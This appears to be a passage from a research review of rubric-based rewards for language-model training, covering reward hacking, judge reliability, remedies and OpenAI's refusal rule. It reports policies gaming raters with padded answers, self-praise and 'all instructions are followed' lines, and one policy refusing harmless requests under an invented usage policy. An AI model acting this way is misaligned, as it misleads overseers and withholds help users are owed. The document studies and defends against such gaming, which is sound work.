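The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to check every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability that the policy gives to each token (a word or word fragment) of those answers, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without it.
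3. They subtract the first average from the second.

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. A typical token is then about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as likely when the rubric is present. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

This helps only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. Even before training, the panel gave the medical answers 0.75, about twice the highest reward that the weak-rater policy reached without seeing the rubric.

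Within each run, the gap and the panel's reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak rater, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, whereas the training reward did not indicate when to stop. But stopping on time made little difference in these runs. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak rater, stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, compared with at most 0.13 points for stopping at the gap's peak.

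The gap cannot detect a bad rubric, because it measures how close the policy's answers are to answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong rater, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the medical answers had become worse in other ways.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the answers of the policy trained with the strong medical rater with those of the base model. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they did not see the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

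| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A stronger rater reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. When one judge rated all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak rater and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong rater, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the base model.

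Part of the likely explanation is that the rubrics give far more weight to what an answer includes than to the faults it avoids. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to avoid errors or other faults had 8.6%. If a change in style raises the satisfaction rate for the first group by 10 percentage points and lowers it for the second by 10, the reward gains 9.0 points and loses only 0.9.

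The imbalance is hard to avoid because people can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could mislead or ramble. As the multitask argument predicts, the policy improved on the more heavily rewarded criteria. It satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for avoidance, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

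On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, so this comparison does not test the effect of training with a balanced reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence about causes is correlational. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, how well an answer met the criteria for inclusion had a correlation of 0.53 with its length, 0.20 with its number of incorrect claims, and practically zero with the share of its claims that were incorrect. Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The researchers also did only one training run for each combination of rater and domain, so they could not measure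 how much the results vary between runs.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with a newer rater, and the failure was worse. Answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195, and a GPT-5.4 judge that did not see the rubric preferred them to the base model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. To test the effect of the imbalance, they had a language model raise the weights of the criteria about things to avoid. The win rate rose only to 8.5%, and the answers were almost as long as before. A larger increase might have done more, but changing the weights cannot penalise faults that the rubric does not list.

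*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B and repeats each run with three random seeds. It checks the answers with judges that have no rubric and against physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The score on HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the held-out physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

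The same paper tests answer length and the choice of weights as explanations. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left the physician score at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Combining the same criteria in a different way helped much more. This suggests that the weighted sum itself is the problem, because it lets easy additions make up for a missed critical decision.

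### Judges without a rubric as a standard

The instructions given to the judges affect how much we can conclude from the 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues call the judges "rubric-free", but the prompt asked them to rate completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall rating. It also told them to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. In effect, the judges applied a second list of concepts, which favoured brevity more than the first.

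The factual correctness rating depends on the number of errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3. Suppose an answer contains 10 claims, one of them wrong. If it triples in length and its claims stay equally reliable, it will contain 30 claims and three errors, and its rating will drop from 5 to 3. Counting errors is reasonable because a patient may act on any of them, but part of the fall in "correctness" may be another effect of length.

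Ryu and colleagues found that win rates depend heavily on the judge's prompt. A policy they trained with a modified reward won 20.7% of comparisons with the base model under the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, but 88.6% under a different prompt. They didn't test the policy trained with the standard reward under the second prompt, so its 3.1% win rate may also depend on the prompt.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared trained policies with the untrained model without seeing any rubric. They preferred the untrained model in these shares of comparisons:

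| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, developers would conclude either that training had worked or that it had made the model worse, depending on which judge they used. In writing, both judges clearly preferred the trained policy, so training on concept scores doesn't always produce the medical result.

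A policy can also game judges that give a single overall score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with such judges. One policy learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. These useless answers also earned high scores from stronger judges that had not supplied the reward. Giving some of the weaker training judges a rubric did not prevent reward hacking.

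The evidence for overall comparisons is stronger when people make them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. The difference was smaller for single judgments, where 66.9% of comparisons matched the intended order, compared with 54.2% for rubrics. The experiment used only 30 tasks, and its quality levels came from changes to the prompt, which might have produced differences that the rubrics were not designed to detect.

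*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) finds that neither holistic rubrics nor rubrics with separate criteria work consistently better for language-model raters. On one task, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.536 with a holistic rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria. On one set of essays, most versions with separate criteria did slightly better than the holistic version.

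In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after it was trained on rubrics, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of their judgments. Thoroughness may improve a research plan more than it improves an answer to a worried parent.

Judges without a rubric are thus a useful second opinion, but their win rates do not directly measure quality. The medical failure is still credible because it also appears on criteria that physicians wrote for another purpose. But a language model applied those criteria, and none of these medical experiments had doctors compare answers from before and after training.

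### Planting a known bias

Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by building a flaw into the reward themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test environment called CHERRL. One rater scores each answer against its rubric, giving a "clean" score between 0 and 1. A second rater checks for one planted feature. The reward is the clean score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The planted feature works like a hidden concept with a known weight.

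The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. They planted one of four preferences in each run, for eight runs in total. The policy exploited six of them. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began:

| Planted preference | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Warm or polite phrases | not exploited | 68 |
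| A fixed format | 301 | not exploited |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Wang and colleagues date the start to the first step at which the total reward is well above the clean score and many high-scoring answers contain the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. This method dates the start precisely in some runs but not in others. For the format preference, for example, the combinations gave starting points from step 301 to step 443.

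They suggest that the policy missed two preferences because the features were rare in those tasks, so it seldom produced them by chance. For the other six, they measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner if they appeared more often in good answers, probably because ordinary training was already rewarding them. Self-praise correlated with worse answers at first, and the policy needed more than 450 steps to exploit it.

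This pattern rests on six runs and is less consistent across datasets. When the bonus was 0.3 instead of 0.5, the VerInstruct format correlated more strongly with good answers than the HealthBench wording did, but the policy exploited it much later (step 316 against step 133). This may be partly because the format was harder to produce. When told directly to use each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the other features.

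Exploitation reduced performance on the task itself. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But a general benchmark can hide such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded some of the same habits.

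Another experiment tested whether an AI agent could tell from training records when exploitation began. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted preference. It compared early and late answers, proposed a suspicious pattern, measured how common the pattern was at different training steps, and narrowed down when it had begun to spread. The best version raised an alert in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also detected exploitation in all six runs, but their average errors were 33 to 70 steps.

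Simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 training steps one at a time, missed three of the six runs, and showing them the scores did not help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when someone sees that it was rare early in training and now appears in nearly every answer.

The detection test included only the six runs with exploitation, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. The planted preferences also leave obvious traces in the text. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as giving credit for a partly met criterion, would not produce a repeated phrase that an agent could count.

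### What visible criteria add to diagnosis

Criterion scores made the rater's errors much easier to study. Mahmoud and colleagues could compare verdicts one criterion at a time, find where the rater gave credit and the panel did not, and sort those cases by cause. With a single overall score, they could have shown that the rater and the panel disagreed, but not on which criteria. Liu and colleagues, whose judges gave overall scores, discovered the fake refusals by reading the answers. This was feasible because a refusal of a harmless request is much easier to notice than a missing half of a compound criterion in a long medical answer.

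None of these studies compared people who saw the criterion scores with people who saw only the total to test who found the problem sooner. The detailed analysis also depended on a panel that checked every criterion, since a reader can't tell from the scores alone which ones are wrong.

They were less useful for finding what the rubric left out. Developers could not have told from the total score, or from the score on any group of criteria, how much worse the medical answers had become. The score on the criteria for things to avoid fell by only two points. Researchers noticed the problem by using judges or physician criteria from outside the rubric. They could then use the readable list to form a hypothesis to test, because they could add up the weights and see how little of the reward depended on avoiding faults.

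Developers can also look for bad incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edits the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measures how the reward changes, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are no larger than noise. A policy could therefore drop the most important advice, mention one more item and earn a higher reward. Developers could find the same incentive by running these edits on an opaque score. With a rubric, they can also see that the unnecessary test isn't penalized because no criterion forbids it.

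## Experiments on making concept scores harder to game

Developers can try to make a rubric harder for a policy to game by adding criteria, rewording them, combining them differently, or varying which ones count. A stronger rater also helps, but much of the damage from gaming remained in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, so most of the remedies below change the rubric or how the rule uses it.

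### Penalising known tricks

The simplest remedy is to add a criterion against a trick once someone has noticed it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early in their experiments, the model misled the rater by adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They therefore added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no artifacts such as long self-evaluation and that its last sentence not be cut off. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so an answer that broke either new criterion could not make up for it by meeting the others.

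He and colleagues say that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they give only an example and no counts. In the example, a user asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the criteria explained after each joke which requirements it met, then revised and repeated the jokes. The policy trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The complete method raised the share of test prompts whose answers met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, but it also included a rater fine-tuned on expert judgments, so this result does not show how much the two criteria contributed.

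This remedy does not reduce transparency, since anyone can read the two lines it adds. However, it covers only tricks that people have already seen, and it relies on the rater to detect text that previously misled it.

### Revising the rubric during training

Some systems look for new ways the policy is gaming its scores while it trains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one such system, DR Tulu (2025), which keeps generating rules against these tricks as they appear.

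Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for strengths that the rubric misses as well as tricks that exploit it. For each training prompt, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version of it. Another language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones. One of them rewards answers that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

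They also prove that the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, adding some with a combined weight of 4 lowers this limit by 40%. The proof assumes that the new criteria are ones people care about and that their weights are right, but o3-mini may get either wrong.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy. For the two AlpacaEval columns, the policy trained on general prompts, and a language model compares its answers with a reference model's. For the other two columns, where the test questions have definite answers, it trained on expert science and mathematics prompts.

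| Training reward | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length | Science questions (GPQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% | 79.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% | 80.1% |
| Same, plus criteria found in training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 80.5% |

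The new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written rubric, but by only 2.4 points after the adjustment for length. With that adjustment, they were also practically level with a fixed set of general criteria, which people can publish in advance. (A variant that always used the starting model's answers for comparison did slightly better, at 31.5%.)

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise the wording and weights of existing criteria. They start from a flaw they call "vacuous credit", in which raters give credit for a criterion that an answer addresses only with generic statements. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and deleted everything that met one criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

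Their rater therefore gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts, so a criterion with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1. Between stages of training, a language model may also rewrite an unclear criterion. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a rewrite only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

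Criteria gain weight when the policy often fails them. If the policy fails one group of criteria 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, a step size of 0.5 multiplies that group's weight by e^(0.5 × 0.2), or about 1.11. Limits on the weights keep an optional criterion from outweighing a comparable essential one.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, MetaRubric beat ordinary training by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three models. But it beat the best of the other training algorithms that did not use MetaRubric by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Within the method, revising the wording and weights does seem to matter. On a hard subset of HealthBench, freezing them lowered the accuracy score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 13.0 to about 9.9, slightly below the 10.6 from ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run.

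### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find the gaps before the policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a rubric that a language model has written and repeat these steps up to seven times:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The rater checks that the answer earns full reward. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
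3. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model confirms that the other valid criteria remain.

In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full reward, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

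The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The original rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 70.1% of pairs and the repaired ones in 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Much of the gain depended on having the attacker write out deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without deliberate flaws. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

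The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some leads were small. On physician-written criteria from HealthBench, RubricArmor raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score from 28.9 to 32.2, while the unrepaired rubrics raised it to 29.6. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. They did not track whether the training reward and a stronger rater's score diverged.

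The finished rubric doesn't change during training, so people can read it beforehand. Developers could also publish the failed answers so that outsiders can see why each repaired criterion is there.

### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt in that step are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

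Suppose one answer is 10 points above average on a single criterion, and another is 1 point above average on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers still lead by 5 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.6. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, which may slow the policy in learning tricks that exploit a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established result. The argument for random pay schemes is different because it relies on workers being averse to risk.

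The policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the rater. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to separate test prompts. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for an 8-billion-parameter policy. "Overclaimed criteria" is the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked as unmet.

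| Measure | Medicine: none dropped | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none dropped | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rater's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the raters | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Overclaimed criteria | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| Full-rubric reward in training | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

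The last row shows that dropout did more than slow learning, but at least 29% of criteria were still overclaimed in every run. Dropout reduces the decline late in training but doesn't prevent it. In science, the stronger rater's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the dropout run's later average. Finding that peak requires regular checks by the stronger rater, which costs about 20 times as much as the training rater.

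The gains in medicine may be noise. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, while the policy without dropout averaged 23.2. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from one run per setting.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so a trick can still earn points after one copy is dropped. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, but the 2.8-point lead comes from comparing the second medical run of each method. In the first medical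 runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy, ProRubric, that changes the weighted sum itself. ProRubric sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Grouping reduces the reward for easy additions. Suppose an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other two criteria in a group of three. Meeting the third then earns the group's weight only 25% of the time, whereas a weighted sum would always give credit for it.

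ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter medical policy's score on physician-written criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model scored 54.1, so training still made the answers worse by this measure. ProRubric also still sums the group scores, so adding more material to an answer can still earn more reward.

ProRubric also gives reviewers less to inspect, because the rater returns one verdict per group of criteria and does not record which criterion failed. The same paper tested a rater that read the whole checklist and returned a single score. This reward showed the least detail of those in the experiment but matched ProRubric, the best remedy, at 36.7.

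A formula could require several criteria to be met at once while keeping the verdict on each one visible. The all-or-nothing reward used by He and colleagues did this, and it reached 58.1% on their benchmark, compared with 53.6% for a reward based on the share of criteria met. However, the benchmark is also scored all-or-nothing, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

### Which route each remedy blocks

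The remedies differ in how far they stop a policy from fooling the rater and from sacrificing qualities that the rubric leaves out.

| Remedy | Fooling the rater | Qualities missing from the list | What people can read before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty criteria | Known tricks | Only those people add | Full rule |
| Criteria found in training | Tricks that o3-mini notices | Those on which paired answers differ | Starting rubric |
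| MetaRubric | Credit for absent or unsupported content | Mostly unaddressed | Starting rubric and limits on revision |
| RubricArmor | Vague wording that raters misapply | Those that an attack reveals | Full rule |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that depend on few criteria | Not added | Full list and dropout rate |
| ProRubric | Not a direct target | A few, through the stated failures | Full rule |

Comparing pairs of answers can miss a quality that all the answers lack. Rezaei and colleagues tell o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the answers, so if they all omit an important warning, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion for it. RubricArmor's attacker can deliberately leave the warning out, but the repairer acts only if the quality judge considers the omission serious. In the main experiments, the same language model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so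 a quality that it overlooks may stay missing from the criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary code to check whatever code can check, which reduces the opportunities to fool the rater. For the remaining criteria, it shows the rater only the context the rater needs. The scores checked by code are easier to audit because anyone can rerun the code, but the method can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions.

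### Tests that rely on language models

Most of the gains above were measured by another language model. RubricArmor used GPT-4.1-mini as its training rater and the closely related GPT-4.1 to judge the trained policies. A trick that raises scores from one may also raise scores from the other, so part of the measured gain could be successful gaming.

Rubric Dropout's two raters come from different companies. This is safer than using two raters from the same company but not conclusive, because raters from different companies also share many errors. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either rater cannot make one score fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that a bias that varies with the policy's style could. Late in training, the ordinary policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists, so part of the decline in one score could reflect that rater's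 bias against this style.

Tests with an answer key avoid this problem and show smaller gains. Replacing the human-written rubric with criteria found in training raised scores by 1.9 points on GPQA and 0.6 on GSM8K. With 4-billion-parameter policies, ProRubric scored 2.5 points higher than the weighted sum on medical exam questions and 0.8 lower on GPQA. Such tests are a poor measure of whether a long answer is clear or buries its main advice, so small gains on them do not show that the remedies failed.

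None of these remedies has faced a planted bias like those of Wang and colleagues, which would show directly how much gaming remains.

### A fixed public rule

A rule does not always have to change to resist gaming. Developers can publish penalty criteria and RubricArmor's repaired rubrics before training, when outsiders' objections can still make a difference.

Rubric Dropout gives up little transparency. Its random choice depends only on the prompt's identifier and the training step, so anyone with the code, the records and the rater's verdicts could reconstruct every reward. The published weights would still be accurate on average, though not for any single step.

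Revision during training is harder to oversee. Rezaei and colleagues trained on 1,500 general prompts for three passes. At about eight new criteria per prompt in each pass, that would produce roughly 36,000 criteria, more than twice the 15,528 that people had written. No person approves the new criteria before they affect the reward. One example in the paper pairs a chemistry question with new criteria about protecting neurons. This may only be a mistake in the figure, but a similar mistake in training could easily go unnoticed.

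Publishing the final rubric would not be enough either. MetaRubric changed 45% of its HealthBench criteria. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final version alone, the policy achieved only 5% of the original gain on HealthBench and 21% of the original gain on a dental imaging benchmark. To explain what shaped a policy, developers would have to log every version of the wording and weights, and the training steps at which each applied. Outsiders could use this log to explain past rewards, but not to object before training. Developers can at least publish the limits on revision in advance, such as MetaRubric's requirement that a rewrite preserve the original meaning.

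Developers can also vary the reward criteria during training and still judge every finished policy by the same public rubric, as Yang, Guo and colleagues do.

### Combining remedies

Researchers have tested some of these techniques together in a single method. He et al. combined penalty criteria with a fine-tuned rater and an all-or-nothing reward. MetaRubric combines evidence checks with revised wording and weights, and removing any of these lowered its scores. Removing the stated failures from ProRubric lowered its physician score from 36.8 to 34.5.

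Most combinations of these methods have been proposed but not tested. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to both Rubric Dropout and revision during training, but they did not test it with either. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tried this. Without an exemption, a 50% dropout rate would disable a penalty for self-praise about half the time. After ProRubric's grouping, dropout could remove at most two items, because the grouping leaves at most five and dropout keeps at least three.

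## Evidence from practical use

Companies have also used concept scores outside research experiments. OpenAI has used them to train models it has released, staff at an insurance company have tried a concept model on real accident reports, and developers use concept scores to grade medical answers and audit new models.

### OpenAI's rule for refusals

The most detailed account from industry is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted a chatbot that refuses harmful requests without lecturing people and still answers harmless ones. Human labels had caused problems. For example, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those that gave an American suicide hotline, which does not help people in other countries.

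The researchers wrote 21 yes/no concepts, which they call propositions, such as "apology", "judgmental" and "insulting language". An automatic classifier first sorts requests into those that call for a brief refusal, those that call for an empathetic refusal (for self-harm) and those that the chatbot should answer. Each type has its own rule, which uses 13 to 18 of the concepts. The researchers built the rules in four steps:

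1. They labelled 518 replies by hand and revised the rater's prompts until its answers matched the labels well.
2. They had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the harmful content. The written policy determines the ranking, so nobody had to label these replies.
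3. The rater gave each concept a probability of "yes", and software fitted a weighted sum of these probabilities to the rankings.
4. In training, the policy's reward was this sum plus the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from people's judgments of helpfulness.

The software fits the weights by minimising a hinge loss. For each pair of replies, the loss is max(0, 1 + total of the worse reply − total of the better reply), so it is zero only if the better reply's total is at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a good refusal 1.2. The concept scores must then add at least 1.8 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer for the loss to be zero.

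The rater's size made a large difference to how often it agreed with the hand labels, as the table shows. The largest model was comparable to GPT-4, and the others used 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computing power in training.

| Concept | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting language | 2.0% | 66.1% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| States inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
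| Judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Apology | 38.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| **Average of all 21** | **43.8%** | **68.1%** | **74.8%** | **93.6%** |

The smallest model did worse than chance, probably because it answered "yes" almost every time when asked about some rare faults. The medium model was far worse than the small one at recognising a refusal, so larger models were not better on every concept. The 93.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same replies.

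At 93.6% accuracy per concept, the largest rater would get all 15 concepts for a brief refusal right on only about 37% of replies if its errors were independent (0.936¹⁵). The total score was much more reliable, with a flawed reply outranking the ideal one in 0.3% to 1.5% of the largest rater's comparisons, depending on the type of request. But the researchers had used the same concept scores to check that each reply had the intended traits, so these were replies that the rater could already judge.

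### Fewer needless refusals, slightly less safety

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large policy. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without harmful content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
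| With the concept rule | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The concept rule did best on F1, which here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. This measure treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, and it ranks the policy with no safety data above the one with human safety data. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the policy with human safety data would be the best of the three if a harmful answer counted as more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. But harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use, which favours the concept rule.

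Only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for a brief refusal, so the safety gap between 97.3% and 100% comes from a few replies. In a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of replies as safe with the concept rule, 98.8% with human safety data and 85.7% with neither. Compared with using neither, the rule prevented most unsafe replies, but about four times as many remained as with human data.

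Much of the automatic evaluation reuses the 21 concepts. It converts each score to a yes or no at a cutoff and omits the fitted weights, but it still relies on the same judgments. A policy that learned to exploit errors in the ratings during training could therefore also score well in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their best protection against it is the human judgments and Llama Guard. Even with this overlap, training with the rule did not always produce the better result. On refusal style, which only the concepts measured, a medium-sized policy trained with the rule gave an ideal refusal 76.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for one trained on human data.

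The comparison also depends on how well OpenAI collected the human data. The first policy trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers found that the data had too few examples of annotators ranking such refusals low, and added more before the comparison above. They argue that a rule avoids this failure because it penalises needless refusals directly, whereas a reward model must learn to do so from examples. They could also correct a rater's prompt and see the effect at once, while a fault in the human data might appear only after training.

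The researchers also tried weights set by hand, which ran in even steps from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for harmful content. When multiplied by 10, these weights gave an F1 score of 92.9, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights on the same medium-sized policy. This fits Dawes's finding that crude weights often do nearly as well as fitted ones. Unlike in Dawes's comparisons, the overall size of the weights mattered, because the rule's score was weighed against the helpfulness score. Multiplying the weights by 10 raised the share of refusals with the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%.

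### How much of the reward people can read

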